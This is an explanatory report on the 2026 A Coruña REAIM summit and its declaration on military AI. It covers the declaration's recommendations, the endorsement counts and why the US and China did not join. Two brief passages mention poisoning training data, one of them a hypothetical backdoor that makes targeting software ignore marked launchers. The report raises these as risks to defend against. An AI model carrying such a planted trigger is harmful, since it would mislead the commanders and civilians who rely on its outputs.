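# The United States, China and the 2026 A Coruña declaration on military AI

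## Military AI, the REAIM summits and the meeting in A Coruña

The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea initiated the REAIM summits in 2023 for governments, companies, academics and civil society groups to discuss how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. Spain's foreign and defence ministries organised the third summit in coordination with the Dutch and South Korean governments. It ended with a non-binding declaration called "Pathways to Action", also known as the A Coruña declaration. According to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration on the closing day. The United States and China sent delegations but did not endorse it.

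The 2026 A Coruña declaration was the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China endorsed. Both countries endorsed the 2023 text, and the United States but not China endorsed the 2024 one, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

### What armed forces use AI for

*Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, reports that states are buying and fielding military AI systems in every domain of the battlefield, and that many of these systems play no part in firing weapons.

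Logistics is the least contentious use of military AI. Software can predict from an engine's sensor readings when a part is likely to fail, so that a crew can replace it before it breaks. Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, Spain's chief of the defence staff, told the summit that this predictive maintenance makes more equipment available. The Spanish defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa, printed the speech in *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026).

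In cyber operations, defenders can use AI models to monitor network traffic for signs of intruders, and attackers can use them to search software for flaws to exploit.

Intelligence analysis is difficult largely because drones and satellites collect more images than people can look at. NATO uses the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, to combine data from many sources into one picture and help analysts pick out objects of military interest. The data is the weak point in such analysis. Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that a representative of Spain's National Cryptologic Centre warned at the A Coruña summit that an enemy could "poison" data sets with false material to produce wrong intelligence.

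Software that finds objects and also proposes which of them to strike is a decision support system. It helps commanders choose, while a person makes the decision. Not all such systems deal with targets. Ermert also lists FELIX, a decision aid at NATO. How much control the person actually has depends on how much time they have, how well they understand the software and how often they overrule it, none of which can be seen from a description of the system.

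An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition (a cross between a drone and a missile) in service since the 1990s. An operator launches it towards an area, where it circles until it picks up an enemy radar signal, then dives into the radar and explodes without anyone approving that particular target.

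Diplomats have mostly handled lethal autonomous weapons separately, through a group of government experts that has examined them in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. REAIM covers all military AI, from spare parts to missiles. That includes decision support systems, which diplomats can easily overlook in talks on autonomous weapons because a human formally remains in charge.

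### How a REAIM summit works

The first REAIM summit came out of a motion the Dutch parliament passed in 2021, which called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The summit covered more than autonomous weapons and took a less binding form than a treaty.

The A Coruña text, REAIM (2026), describes the summit series as a "State-led, multistakeholder initiative" that is meant to develop ideas alongside other diplomatic processes. Companies exhibit products and sit on panels, academics present research, and campaigners can put their case to officers and diplomats, but the official list of endorsers contains only states.

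Most of the work on the document comes before the summit. An agreement between the foreign ministry and the city, published in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (*Resolución de 22 de enero de 2026, de la Secretaría General Técnica*, 2026), made the ministry responsible for regional consultations and preparatory meetings. Kenya hosted the African consultations in 2024 and 2025. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, UNIDIR (2026), designed and ran the 2025 round and has advised each host government. Ministers then settle the final wording at the summit, and the hosts announce the document and the states that support it. The A Coruña timetable gave this last step half an hour, which left little time for bargaining.

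Endorsing the document means being publicly listed as a country that supports it. Press reports usually say that countries "signed" it, but it is not a treaty. There is also no vote, so the A Coruña recommendations did not need a majority of the states present. Ermert correctly noted that they did not win one, which is politically awkward. A government that dislikes a paragraph can argue against it during the drafting and, if it loses, stay off the list. It can also join later. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 names.

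### Treaties, resolutions and declarations

A treaty is binding under international law on the states that join it. This makes it strong, but joining normally requires ratification at home, which is slow. Progress under the CCW is even slower because its expert group on autonomous weapons works by consensus, so a single state can hold up the rest.

The UN General Assembly adopts resolutions by vote, with one vote for each member state. These resolutions are generally recommendations and do not oblige states to change what their armed forces do, but they can start work within the UN itself. After the 2024 summit, the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored Resolution 79/239 on military AI, which asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others and write a report. They followed it in 2025 with Resolution 80/58, which called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in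 June 2026.

A political declaration such as Pathways to Action is the least binding of the three. Governments state publicly how they intend to behave. No parliament has to ratify the promise and no court can enforce it, so a government that breaks it risks little beyond its reputation. This lets willing states agree quickly on practical matters, such as how to test a system or train its operators, without waiting for the unwilling. But the states whose conduct matters most can decline to join without legal consequences.

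International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, already limits whom and what a force may attack and by what means, including when the attack is planned with AI. Declining to endorse a REAIM declaration does not change a country's obligations under that law.

### The Hague, Seoul, A Coruña

The Netherlands organised the first summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. Some 2,000 delegates attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), and the summit produced the Call to Action as its outcome document. At the same meeting, the Dutch government launched the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that reported in September 2025, and the United States launched its own declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy.

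South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom co-hosted it, and 96 countries sent representatives, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. After a ministerial roundtable, states endorsed the summit's document, the Blueprint for Action.

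Spain was due to host the summit in the second half of 2025, but the meeting was delayed until February 2026. RSIS suggests that governments lost some of their momentum in the interval. The Spanish hosts wanted the third document, Pathways to Action, to move from principles to practice and so address a known weakness of the Blueprint. *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, a preview in the law and policy journal Just Security, described the Blueprint as "light on how to operationalize the various actions".

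All three hosts are middle powers, states that have diplomatic weight but are not great powers. REAIM has no permanent mechanism to keep the summits going, so it relies on the hosts to do this. The Spanish foreign ministry set aside up to two million euros for the conference centre and an official meal. The A Coruña summit ended without an announcement about whether there would be a fourth.

### The two days in A Coruña

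The organisers divided the programme into three thematic clusters. The first covered the technical requirements for making a system explainable, traceable, testable and subject to human control. The second covered applications in and outside combat. A draft timetable, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Program (Tentative)*, listed sessions on AI-enabled weapons and cyber operations, as well as on supply chains, mine clearance, disaster relief and the monitoring of arms control agreements. The third covered governance, including how REAIM should fit with the UN processes.

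A storm over Galicia disrupted both days of the summit. On the first day, the defence minister, Margarita Robles, missed the opening ceremony because her plane had to land in Santiago de Compostela, but she reached the venue later. The next day, the foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, was due to speak in the closing session, but his plane had to turn back to Madrid, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *Storm prevents Albares from participating in the world summit* (2026). A senior official, Alberto Ucelay, closed the summit instead.

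The first plenary session was about artificial general intelligence, AI "agents" that carry out tasks by themselves, and human control. Two of the military figures present seemed to disagree about control. López Calderón called the "human in the loop" a non-negotiable legal and moral requirement for the Spanish forces. Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, said that the rule that a human must trigger a weapon was outdated and no longer held even for conventional weapons. Their positions may be closer than they sound, because López Calderón's speech tied the phrase to people answering for what a system does, and van der Vlugt also wanted clear responsibility along the whole chain of command. But if the Spanish phrase has its usual meaning, they would disagree about a weapon like Harpy. The declaration doesn't settle the question. In it, states affirm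 that decision-support software should support human judgement and not replace it, with a degree of human involvement "appropriate" to the circumstances.

Industry played a larger part than it normally does at an intergovernmental meeting. Companies demonstrated products in an exhibition on both days. Navantia, a state-owned Spanish shipbuilder, showed a digital system for ships that it had developed with the University of Vigo. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a framework of voluntary guidelines for firms that supply military AI. Microsoft and Hitachi America had collaborated on the framework, which was still unfinished, and UNIDIR was looking for more companies to help develop it.

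On the second day, ministers and their stand-ins attended a high-level segment. Just Security had written beforehand that they would finalise the document there. Meanwhile, the other participants had further plenaries and side events, including a presentation of the Global Commission's report. The final statement came in the afternoon.

Sources differ on how many people and countries attended. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026) gives more than 1,500 registered participants. Ermert reported 1,200 participants and the defence ministry's magazine over 1,000, so many of those registered probably did not attend. The number of countries matters more, because headlines about the result use it to show what share endorsed the declaration. Reuters counted 85 countries. The foreign ministry counted "more than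 80 delegations" from countries and international organisations together, and the magazine reported some 85 delegations. If the figure of 85 includes organisations, the number of states was somewhat lower and the share that endorsed somewhat higher. The difference is modest, since 35 out of 85 is 41 per cent and 35 out of 75 would be 47 per cent.

Horowitz and Kahn, both listed as speakers at the summit, write in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the American and Chinese delegations were "substantially smaller" than in Seoul, but they give no numbers. Delegation size is also a rough measure of interest, since the organisers had asked for a "1 + 2" format, presumably a head and two others. Other evidence also suggests that Washington was less interested. The United States had helped to drive the first two summits, but Just Security reported before the third that it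 would not do so again. Li Chijiang, deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation at a working level, according to the Chinese readout relayed in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

Russia was absent. The hosts had not invited it in 2023 or in 2024, according to The Korea Times (2024).

American and Chinese experts were more visible at the summit than their governments' officials. The final timetable, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Summit 2026* (2026), lists Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, in the plenary on military applications, and Kahn on a panel with Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The panel's subject was confidence-building measures, voluntary steps such as sharing policies or opening a hotline that make one state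 less likely to misread another. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution in Washington already run an unofficial dialogue between the two countries on AI and security, and UNIDIR met the Tsinghua team in A Coruña to discuss what others could learn from it.

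## What the A Coruña declaration asks of states

Pathways to Action has 28 numbered paragraphs. The endorsing states use the first seven to set out their general view of military AI and to note what has happened since the Seoul summit. The other 21 are recommendations. Five concern law and general practice, nine concern measures within a country, three concern measures between countries, and four concern work with industry and academia.

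Reuters described the declaration as a commitment to "20 principles", but that number does not appear in the text. Reuters may have counted paragraphs 8 to 27 (leaving out paragraph 28, a request to the hosts of future summits), or it may have confused the declaration with the 2024 Blueprint, which has 20 numbered points. "Principles" is also a loose term here. The endorsers wrote that the time had come to put the principles of the first two summits into operation, and most of the recommendations are actions to take.

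The declaration begins with the benefits of military AI, which "when appropriately applied" can keep soldiers out of danger, protect civilians better and help commanders decide sooner. It also names the risks of miscalculation, bias, loss of control and escalation. The claim about civilians is still largely unproven. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the Global Commission (GC REAIM), found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm.

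### Verbs and qualifiers

Every recommendation comes under paragraph 7, where the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to do what follows. The stakeholders include companies, universities and civil society groups as well as governments. Even the firmest recommendation is therefore an invitation, though the verbs used in the recommendations differ a good deal in how much they leave open.

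| How much the verb leaves open | Verbs | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| Little: the thing itself should happen | uphold, ensure, conduct, maintain, identify and adopt | Compliance with international law, accountability, training, legal reviews of weapons, audit trails, operating procedures |
| Some: states should work towards it | develop, promote, strengthen, undertake | Responsible design, testing, data protection, confidence-building measures, help for developing countries |
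| A lot: thinking about it or recommending it is enough | consider, encourage, explore | Risk assessments, clear chains of command, a national focal point, visits to facilities, crisis communication |
| Nearly everything: a statement is enough | recognise, emphasise | The limits of assurance, human judgement in decision support |

These choices of wording follow no single obvious logic. The declaration uses "ensure" and "conduct" for training and legal reviews, even though training takes time and legal reviews need specialists. Risk assessments are routine in most armed forces, yet a ministry can meet paragraph 14 by considering one and deciding against it.

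The declaration's qualifiers weaken its requests further. States should share information on their policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review "where consistent with national security". They should explore visits to each other's facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security", and take confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". Each government judges for itself what its security allows, so it could cite the first phrase to justify sharing nothing. But few defence ministries would endorse a text without that phrase, and policies and review methods are among the less secret information that armed forces hold.

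The endorsers call for compliance with "applicable international law". The word "applicable" allows a government that has not joined a particular treaty to support the declaration without taking on that treaty's rules.

### Law, accountability and assurance

The first group of recommendations begins with the law of armed conflict and human rights law, which states should uphold throughout an AI system's life. Paragraph 9 adds a "responsible by design" approach. In practice, this means that lawyers, ethicists and future users take part from the time a ministry first writes down what it wants to buy until it retires the system. GC REAIM's reason is that the soldiers who end up with a flawed system usually have little power to fix it.

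Under paragraph 10, states and individuals, not machines and algorithms, bear the legal and ethical responsibility for decisions, and states should avoid "accountability gaps". Such a gap can arise when a strike goes wrong and everyone involved has a plausible excuse. The officer may have trusted the software, the engineer may never have seen the battlefield, and the official who bought the system may have relied on the company's test results. To close the gap, a ministry would have to decide in advance who is responsible for each step. Because the paragraph also covers omissions, those responsible would include an official who skipped a test.

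One tool for this came up at a workshop the day before the summit. HCSS (2026), the Hague research centre that serves as the Global Commission's secretariat, describes applying a "RACI matrix" to the life cycle of a military AI system. This management chart records who does each task, who answers for it, whom they must consult and whom they must inform.

Paragraph 11 covers AI assurance, the work of gathering evidence that a system is reliable, secure and able to withstand attack. The endorsers want stakeholders to anticipate "fast capability advances that may outpace assurance methods". They give as examples artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would go well beyond human ability. Neither term appears in the 2023 or 2024 document.

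Testers can check a program that monitors engines because they know what goes in, what should come out and what a mistake looks like. With a system that can attempt almost any task, they would have to test a small sample and hope the results hold for the rest. If the system's judgement became better than their own, they might no longer be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Updates add to the difficulty because earlier test results may not apply to the new version. For systems that keep learning in use, GC REAIM recommends more regular testing and fresh checks after significant updates.

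However, the declaration attaches no measure to its passage on AGI. The endorsers do not promise to hold back a system they cannot test. The testing recommendation in paragraph 15 also fits narrow software much better than a general system, because it ties each system to defined uses. The AGI passage is perhaps best read as an admission that the rest of the document may not suit the technology for long.

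### Buying a tool that proposes targets

An example helps explain paragraphs 12 to 20. Suppose a medium-sized country buys software from a foreign company. The software searches drone video for rocket launchers and gives an officer a list of proposed targets, each with a confidence score. The officer approves or rejects each target. According to the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems*, armed forces increasingly use this kind of software across the "targeting cycle", the process of identifying, evaluating and attacking targets.

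The buyer must first decide what the officer's approval should involve. Under paragraph 12, which covers software that supports human judgement, the right degree of human involvement depends on factors such as the operational context and the operator's training and fatigue. An officer might have an afternoon to study images of a launcher parked in a depot, but approval means much less if the launcher will drive away in four minutes. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026), an article on an international law blog, notes that an operator may lack the contextual information needed to judge whether an attack on a proposed target is lawful. A state that took paragraph 12 seriously would therefore want the screen to show the video and the surroundings as well as the score. But the paragraph sets no minimum time or information, so a less careful state could call almost any arrangement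 appropriate.

Under paragraph 13, military personnel should take part in development and testing. Here the company has already built the tool, but they can still help to test and adapt it. Operators and their commanders should also go through a structured familiarisation phase before using the tool in operations. One purpose would be to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. GC REAIM also warns of anchoring, where an early machine estimate of casualties influences later human estimates even after new data contradicts it. Instructors could put false targets into an exercise and count how many the officers catch.

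Before deploying the tool, the army should consider a risk assessment that covers legal, humanitarian and operational risks, and it should update the assessment as conditions change (paragraph 14). The army might well find the tool acceptable in open desert but not in a city.

Paragraph 15 covers testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), the checks that a system works as intended. States should promote TEVV and write it into their procurement rules, so the army could refuse to pay until the tool passes. The most useful part is the last, under which states should associate each system with defined uses for which they have tested it. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the company tested the tool on 500 images of launchers and 500 of ordinary lorries. It found 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the lorries, so 475 of its 485 proposals were correct,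 or 98 per cent. The army then flies its drones over a district with 10 launchers and 2,000 lorries. At the same error rates, the tool will propose nine or ten launchers and 40 lorries, so about four proposals in five will be wrong, because launchers are much rarer in the district than they were in the test.

The army should next conduct a legal review to check, before fielding the tool, that it can use it lawfully (paragraph 16). The paragraph covers "weapons, means, and methods of warfare enabled by AI", and states could disagree about whether this includes software that only proposes targets.

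Paragraph 17 covers data protection. An enemy with access to the training images could train the software to ignore launchers with a certain pattern on the roof. The buyer would want to know where the company got its images and who could alter them, and would have to protect its own drone video in the same way.

Under paragraph 18, states should maintain audit trails throughout a system's life, along with a way to report incidents. Audit trails are records that let someone later reconstruct what happened. GC REAIM lists what they should contain, including the model's settings, its training data, software patches, its outputs and the points at which a human intervened. A buyer without its own developers would need a contract that gives it access to much of this, and the seller may regard some of it as a trade secret.

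Under paragraph 19, the army should adopt procedures that keep people accountable for decisions, through its doctrine, its rules of engagement and the design of the system. It might require a second source, such as a report from troops on the ground, before anyone approves a strike near houses. For design, GC REAIM describes "defeaters", signals that give an operator grounds to question what the software proposes. In this tool, one could be a notice that the video is twenty minutes old.

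In paragraph 20, the endorsers only encourage states to define clear chains of command and control, and to consider measures such as digital forensics and after-action reviews. These matter most when something goes wrong. If an army strikes a farm lorry by mistake, investigators with a full audit trail might learn that the officer approved the target in six seconds, and that nobody had retested the software since its developer updated it the week before. They could then ask who was supposed to order the retest. Without records or assigned duties, they would know only that a human had approved the strike.

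### Coordination at home and abroad

The last national measure, in paragraph 21, is a focal point, "for example, a Chief Responsible AI Officer or equivalent". This official would coordinate the work across government and be a contact for foreign counterparts. Appointing one would cost little and be easy for outsiders to verify, so it is a little surprising that the declaration doesn't use a stronger verb than "encourage".

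The international measures start with shared understandings of what AI does in different military applications. Two armies can hardly compare rules for decision support if one uses the term to include route planning and the other uses it only for targeting. States need only consider the confidence-building measures in paragraph 23, which are the exchange of policies, joint seminars and table-top exercises (crisis rehearsals held as discussions), visits to facilities, and crisis communication. If a drone with faulty navigation software crossed a border, for example, the government on the other side might have minutes to decide whether an attack had begun. A crisis hotline agreed beforehand would let the drone's owner explain the fault, although the other government would still have to believe the explanation.

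Paragraph 24 is about helping countries with less expertise, through regional centres, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts. This may be more useful than the rest of the international section to the many governments at the summit that buy military software rather than build it.

The final group of recommendations concerns industry and academia. States should support research on interpretability (why a model produces its outputs) and robustness (how well it copes with unfamiliar or hostile inputs). They should also tell their own companies about the three REAIM documents and invite them to address problems in user interface design. No recommendation requires a government to make any of this a condition for selling to its armed forces, though the procurement clause on TEVV comes closest.

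### What changed after The Hague and Seoul

The Call to Action, REAIM (2023), was mainly a statement of awareness. Seven of its 25 points open with "We recognise", and in one of them the endorsers admit that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" the implications of military AI. The Blueprint for Action, REAIM (2024), was more substantive. An RSIS (2025) commentary identified its points on human control over nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data governance as potentially important for later norms. But on testing, training and oversight, the endorsers mostly committed to further discussion.

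In a closing speech, South Korea's foreign minister called the Blueprint a foundation and said that the next task was to turn principles into concrete actions (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024).

| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A warning about adopting AI before enough testing | Further discussion of testing protocols | TEVV in policy, doctrine and procurement, tied to defined uses |
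| Legal reviews | Nothing | Encouragement to develop procedures | States conduct them |
| Records | Nothing specific | Personnel able to trace outputs | Audit trails and incident reporting |
| Human role | Human responsibility and oversight | Human judgement and control over the use of force | Human judgement in decision support |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control and involvement | Nothing |
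| AGI and superintelligence | Nothing | Nothing | Named as possible challenges to assurance |

The 2026 text is the most concrete of the three on practical matters. An official could turn its paragraphs on training, testing and records into a checklist, which would be difficult with the Call to Action. This level of detail may have reduced support for the text. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

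The most conspicuous loss is the nuclear language, as the 2026 REAIM text does not contain the word "nuclear". In 2024, the endorsers called it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" plausibly extends this beyond the order to fire to the early-warning systems that leaders use to learn whether missiles are on the way.

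RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because states with nuclear weapons do not want conditions on how they deploy them. It notes that all of them voted against or abstained on Resolution 80/23, a 2025 General Assembly text on AI and nuclear risk. But this can't be the whole explanation. The 2024 wording came from an August 2022 joint working paper by three nuclear powers, the United States, France and the United Kingdom, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The United States then endorsed the Blueprint that repeated it. These governments seem willing to accept the principle when they have written it themselves. The drafters may also have cut the nuclear passage in an unsuccessful attempt to bring China back, since Just Security reported that it was China's main objection to the Blueprint.

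Other omissions have drawn less notice. The Blueprint called for appropriate human involvement in all military AI, including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". In Pathways to Action, the passage on human involvement follows a sentence about decision support systems, and the document never uses the phrase "human control". It mentions autonomous weapons only in the preamble, in a reference to the expert group in Geneva, although the paragraph on legal reviews would cover them. It also drops the 2024 passages on an arms race and on keeping AI from helping the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Another line it leaves out stressed that work on responsible AI need not hamper research and innovation, which might have appealed to governments worried about overregulation.

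The declaration's text became more detailed about how to manage a system but weaker on which decisions people must keep for themselves. That trade-off is reasonable if the aim is a working manual, but less so for those who saw REAIM as a place to set limits.

### What became of the Global Commission's recommendations

The Global Commission was supposed to supply much of the practical content. Its chair, Byung-se Yun, and 17 commissioners held meetings in five regions before publishing their report. Their three guiding principles are that military AI must comply with international law, that its developers must follow structured design and testing processes that keep responsibility with people, and that the people involved must have the training and support to make informed decisions.

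In paragraph 4, the endorsing states "take note" of the report, which in diplomatic usage acknowledges a document without agreeing to it. HCSS treats the mention as proof that the report contributed directly to policy, but as the commission's secretariat it has an interest in saying so. The content the states borrowed from the report is better evidence of its influence.

RSIS compared the two texts and found that the states had broadly adopted the three principles but only two of the five core recommendations. The two they adopted were to anchor military AI in ethics and international law, and to have national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life. They left out a legally binding agreement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a permanent international dialogue, and a central network of experts.

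This count somewhat understates the commission's influence. Audit trails, incident reporting and after-action reviews all appear in the commission's detailed guidance, and paragraph 27 of the declaration, on human-machine interaction and user interfaces, closely follows the wording of its advice to industry. The declaration also faintly reflects two of the missing recommendations. The commission wanted a yearly REAIM meeting that could become permanent, perhaps within the UN, and the endorsers at least refer to "upcoming REAIM hosts". They also propose regional centres and hubs in place of a central expert network. RSIS attributes the reluctance to create new international bodies to the cost of sustaining them.

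One weakness of the nuclear recommendation is that its heading calls for agreement "at a legally binding level", while the text below it would accept national policy declarations, which need not be binding. GC REAIM also notes that France, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all already made some commitment to human control. Restating that commitment in the A Coruña declaration would have required little of them, but the declaration doesn't include it.

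The commission also proposed a binding agreement to prevent incidents with military AI. It modeled this on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave when they met, after a series of accidents in the 1960s. GC REAIM credits that agreement with dramatically reducing the risk of unintended clashes, and attributes its success to its narrow focus on one way that a war neither side wanted could start. The only trace of this proposal in Pathways to Action is the invitation to consider crisis communication.

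## Who endorsed the declaration, who held back, and how support has changed

Published totals of the A Coruña declaration's endorsers differ, mostly because governments kept joining after the summit. The summit's announcement gave 34 endorsing states. Reuters reported 35 on the closing day, 5 February 2026, perhaps because one more government had confirmed its support by then. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later. By early July, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's website listed 45.

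Five governments endorsed the declaration in the first three weeks after the summit, and another five did so in the following four months. The ministry lists the endorsers alphabetically and without dates, so the list doesn't show which ten joined after the summit. Reuters named seven that endorsed it on the first day: Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

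### The 45 endorsers

Most of the endorsers are European. The list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members and 22 of the European Union's 27. Because many countries belong to both organisations, the two together account for 28 of the 45 names. The other 17 are:

- Armenia, Georgia, Switzerland and Ukraine
- Australia, Japan, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal
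- Chile, Ecuador and Panama

Eight NATO members did not endorse the declaration. Five of them, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, are also the only EU members that did not endorse it. The other three are the United States, Montenegro and North Macedonia. All five Nordic countries endorsed it, unlike the three Baltic states.

Every member of the G7 group of rich democracies endorsed the declaration except the United States. No member of BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and several newer members) endorsed it. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom did.

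Israel, India, Brazil and New Zealand also did not endorse the declaration. Israel's absence matters because its companies build and export weapons with a high degree of autonomy, such as Harpy. India has one of the world's largest armed forces, and its rival Pakistan did endorse. New Zealand's absence is more surprising because it usually works closely with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom on security. But none of these four endorsed the 2023 document either, so their absence doesn't help explain why support fell.

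Endorsements, which RSIS uses to gauge how far states support limits on military AI, are a rough measure. A government may not endorse the text because it finds it too demanding, because it finds it too weak and would prefer a treaty, or because its officials did not get round to it.

### The three summits side by side

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
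|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Endorsements at or just after the close | 57 | 61 | 35 |
| Later count | None used here | None used here | 45 (July 2026) |
| Attendance | Some 2,000 delegates | 1,952 participants from 96 countries | More than 1,500 people registered; about 85 countries |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
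| China | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse |

The figure of 57 comes from the Government of the Netherlands' (2023) official list, dated the closing day of the summit. DutchNews reported 60 countries at the time, probably a rounded number. The figure of 61 for Seoul comes from *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), which South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two days after the summit. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) gives the same number and also reports the attendance figures.

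Press reports sometimes get China's record wrong. The Reuters report from A Coruña stated that around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the United States", had endorsed a blueprint at the two earlier summits. This is true only of Seoul, as China is on the official Dutch list for 2023. *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, an earlier Reuters report by Lee, correctly included China among the endorsers of the Call to Action. The error hides the order in which the two powers stopped endorsing the summit documents, China in 2024 and the United States in 2026.

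The three totals can be compared fairly only if they date from about the same time after each summit. Even the closing-day figures are a little uncertain. Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024) reported that on the last day in Seoul it was not immediately clear how many of the countries present were endorsing the text. The Dutch government could also have added a name or two to its list without changing the date. But a few names either way would make little difference. On the closing-day figures, 39 per cent fewer countries endorsed the text in A Coruña than in The Hague, and 43 per cent fewer than in Seoul.

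With the July figure of 45, the gap with the two earlier texts narrows to 21 per cent and 26 per cent. That comparison unfairly favours the A Coruña declaration, because it counts five months of endorsements for the 2026 text and a few days' at most for the earlier ones. Endorsement lists normally only grow, so any late endorsements of the 2023 and 2024 documents would widen the gap again. Support therefore fell on either measure, by somewhere between a fifth and two fifths.

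Lower attendance accounts for only a small part of the fall in endorsements. In Seoul, 61 of 96 countries endorsed the document, or 64 per cent. At the same rate, the 85 countries in A Coruña would have produced 54 endorsements on the closing day, but there were 35.

Still, a large minority had held back before A Coruña. Horowitz and Kahn write that the delegations present "largely backed" the first two documents, but TRT World reported in *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others* that roughly 30 did not back the Blueprint, and the totals above imply 35. In A Coruña, about 50 of the countries attending did not endorse the declaration that day.

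### Which countries left and which joined

Of the 57 names on the 2023 list, 33 are also on the 2026 list and 24 are not. The 2026 list has 12 new names. The table groups the names by region and uses current NATO membership.

| Group | 2023 | 2026 | On the 2023 list only | On the 2026 list only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and EU members | 31 | 28 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovakia, United States | Albania, Austria, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland |
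| Rest of Europe and the Caucasus | 6 | 4 | Azerbaijan, Moldova, Serbia | Ukraine |
| Arab countries | 8 | 1 | Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar, Tunisia, Yemen | None |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2 | 3 | Rwanda, Zimbabwe | Ghana, Kenya, Senegal |
| Latin America | 3 | 3 | El Salvador | Panama |
| Rest of Asia and Oceania | 7 | 6 | China, Malaysia, Mongolia | Pakistan, Philippines |
| Total | 57 | 45 | 24 | 12 |

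The biggest regional change, which coverage of the summit has mostly overlooked, was among Arab countries. Eight of them endorsed the Call to Action, but only Morocco endorsed Pathways to Action. Those seven departures equal more than half of the net fall of 12 countries. Eight NATO and EU countries also left the list, but five joined it, for a net loss of three. The list has therefore become more Western, with NATO and EU members making up 62 per cent of it, up from 54 per cent in 2023.

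Some of these countries may have left in 2024 rather than 2026. Changes since Seoul are harder to trace because the South Korean ministry's announcement gives the number of endorsers but not their names. At least 16 of the 61 must have dropped out, since the 2026 list has only 45 countries, and more did if any of the 45 had not endorsed the Blueprint.

Two of the dropouts are certain, the United States and Brunei. Brunei was one of only three Southeast Asian endorsers of the Blueprint, along with Singapore and the Philippines, according to Harjani (2025), in *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game*. Malaysia, an endorser in 2023, must therefore have left by then. Harjani thought Singapore's first challenge as a co-host would be to bring in more of its neighbours, but the number of endorsers from the region fell from three to two.

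### Strained relations with Washington

The most common explanation for the fall is that the United States and its allies were on bad terms. Several attendees and delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about transatlantic relations made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a government finds it difficult to support a statement of principle that Washington might oppose when it doesn't know where it will stand with Washington in a year. RSIS mentions some of the tensions behind this uncertainty, including fears in early 2026 that the United States would annex Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies.

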